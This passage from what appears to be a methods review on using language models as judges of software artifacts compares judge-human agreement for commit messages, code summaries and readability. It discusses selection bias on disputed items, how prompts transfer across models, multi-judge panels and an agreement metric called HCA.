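| Quality and group | Share of messages | GPT-4 | Humans with one another | Held-out human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What, all | 100% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| What, high | 8.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What, partial | 46.5% | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| What, low | 45.0% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Why, all | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
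| Why, high | 21.2% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why, partial | 28.8% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Why, low | 50.0% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 was clearly worse than a held-out human on "what" in every group. Its alpha of 0.41 is also much lower than the Spearman correlation of 0.65 that Zeng and colleagues report. One possible reason is that GPT-4's scores were consistently too high or too low, which lowers alpha but not a rank correlation.

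On "why", GPT-4 reaches 0.75, below the held-out human's 0.78. It seems to beat humans if its result is compared instead with their agreement with one another, which is 0.69. Against the held-out human, GPT-4 is ahead only on the disputed messages, by 0.06, which is within the margin of error.

### The apparent advantage on disputed items

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had earlier divided items by human agreement this way in *Beyond correlation*. In one of their tests, Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence follows from another. Across all items, its alpha with the majority label was 0.72, and alpha among the five human labellers was 0.70. On items where all five agreed, the model's alpha was 0.83 and the humans' was, by definition, 1.00. On items where they agreed least, the model's alpha was 0.37 and the humans' was 0.04.

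A poor judge can also produce that last result. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin toss will always match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that random labels can appear to perform reasonably well when people disagree on many items.

A matched baseline doesn't fully solve this problem, as the code summaries show. Crupi and colleagues collected these 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, and three people rated each one for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.11 to 0.30 below the matched human baseline on all three criteria in both languages. But when all three raters disagreed about content adequacy, it scored 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human baseline was about zero, so it led by 0.43 in each language.

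The lead comes largely from how the researchers picked the disputed items. They put a summary in the low-agreement group when its raters' scores differed, so agreement among those raters is necessarily low there. They didn't use the judge's score to select items.

He and colleagues tested this by using a human rater as the judge. They held out one of the three human ratings, counted a summary as disputed if the other two differed, and evaluated the held-out rating as if a model had produced it. The human rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, evaluated the same way, led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its original lead is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

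Having six raters makes it possible to separate selection from measurement more cleanly. He and colleagues used three developers to pick the disputed commit messages and the other three to measure agreement, then averaged over all 20 ways of splitting the panel. GPT-4's lead on "why" shrank to 0.03.

This matters for comparing prompts as well as for comparing models with people. A prompt can improve the judge's results on disputed items by leading it to give middling scores, which stay close to the median human rating on each item. If the judge then does worse on items where people agree, the overall figure may not show it.

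### The same prompts on newer models

He and colleagues also gave the published prompts, word for word, to three newer models and tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several judgments and use their own procedures. The table shows each judge's alpha with the median human score over all items. The original judge is GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

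| Judge | Commit messages, what | Commit messages, why | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Original judge | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

All three newer models did better than GPT-4 on "what" and worse on "why" when they used the commit message prompt that Zeng and colleagues had chosen for GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.13 higher than GPT-4 on "what" and 0.15 lower on "why". On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo had scored 0.45 with one prompt, and the newer models scored between −0.01 and 0.24 with the same one.

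A prompt selected on one model thus did not work equally well on others. The experiment tested only one prompt per task on the newer models, so it can't show whether a different prompt would have restored the lost agreement. The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the choice of prompt matters. For "why", Llama did best with chain of thought alone, QwQ-32B with few-shot alone, and Qwen2.5 with both. A team that changes its judge model should therefore compare prompts again.

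### Panels of judges

CodeVisionary and SE-Jury replace a single prompt with a panel of judges, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. In *CodeVisionary* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model first gathers evidence about the program by running it, checking its style, searching the web or taking screenshots. Three judges then score the program, see one another's scores and reasons, and negotiate for up to four rounds.

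On 363 answers to difficult coding tasks, CodeVisionary's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.27 with expert scores, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for a plain prompt, ICE-Score and CodeJudge. All four methods used GPT-4o. CodeVisionary's correlation fell to 0.22 when several independent scores replaced the negotiation between judges, and to 0.19 when no tests were run, so running the code contributed at least as much as the negotiation.

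SE-Jury relies on different prompts for the same model. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, where the method still has the name SWE-Judge, use five strategies:

- score the program directly
- score it, then reconsider the score and the reasons
- decide whether it is equivalent to a reference solution
- write test cases and work out whether it would pass them
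- list what makes the reference solution correct and look for the same properties

The direct strategy can be used with or without a reference, which makes six variants and 57 possible teams of two or more. For each dataset, the method picks the team that agrees best with the known scores of ten items from that dataset, then averages the team's scores. This selection helped on three of four datasets, even though ten items are very few for choosing among 57 teams. It raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.78 on program repairs but made little difference on code for a card game.

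The size of SE-Jury's apparent advantage also depends on the correlation measure. On CoNaLa, its Pearson correlation with human grades was 0.71, compared with 0.30 for ICE-Score, but their Spearman correlations were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.66. A few misread or extreme scores can produce this pattern because they distort Pearson correlation far more than Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks.

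He and colleagues ran both panels on GPT-5.4-mini to limit the cost, and neither was consistently better than that model alone. SE-Jury did especially badly on commit messages, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues designed it to judge correctness against a reference. Both panels scored above the held-out human on readability, but the differences were within the margin of error.

### When the labels can't rank the judges

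The readability result is hard to interpret because the raters agreed so little. He and colleagues examined it with a second measure, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which doesn't reduce the ratings to a median. It uses three average distances for each item: C between two human raters, D between the judge and a rater, and R between a random scorer and a rater. The random scorer gives each score as often as people do overall. Then

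w = max(0, R − C)

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A random scorer gets 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. The weight w is large when people agree and zero when they agree no better than chance.

He and colleagues give an example with three items rated from 1 to 5, with all scores equally common. The raters give the first item 5, 5 and 5, so C is 0, R is 2 and the weight is 2. They give the second item 4, 4 and 3, so its weight is 0.67. They give the third item 1, 3 and 5, so its weight is 0 and it doesn't count. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

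On readability, a typical human rater was hardly closer to the other raters than random scores were. CodeVisionary had an HCA of 1.13, SE-Jury 1.09 and GPT-5.4-mini alone 0.99, with widely overlapping intervals. The three newest models had lower alphas than Mistral Large but slightly higher HCAs (0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.82), so their order relative to Mistral Large depended on the measure. When human raters agree this little, a small gain from a new prompt on either measure is very weak evidence that the judge improved.

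Closer agreement with human raters doesn't prove that a new prompt improved the judge, even if the raters agree with one another, because another group might agree on different ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two panels. For the four qualities rated, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did.

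Replacing the judge with models up to 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings stayed near zero. A team with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have missed the improvement. Likewise, a prompt that improves the judge's agreement with the nine students who rated readability may not improve its agreement with a company's senior developers.
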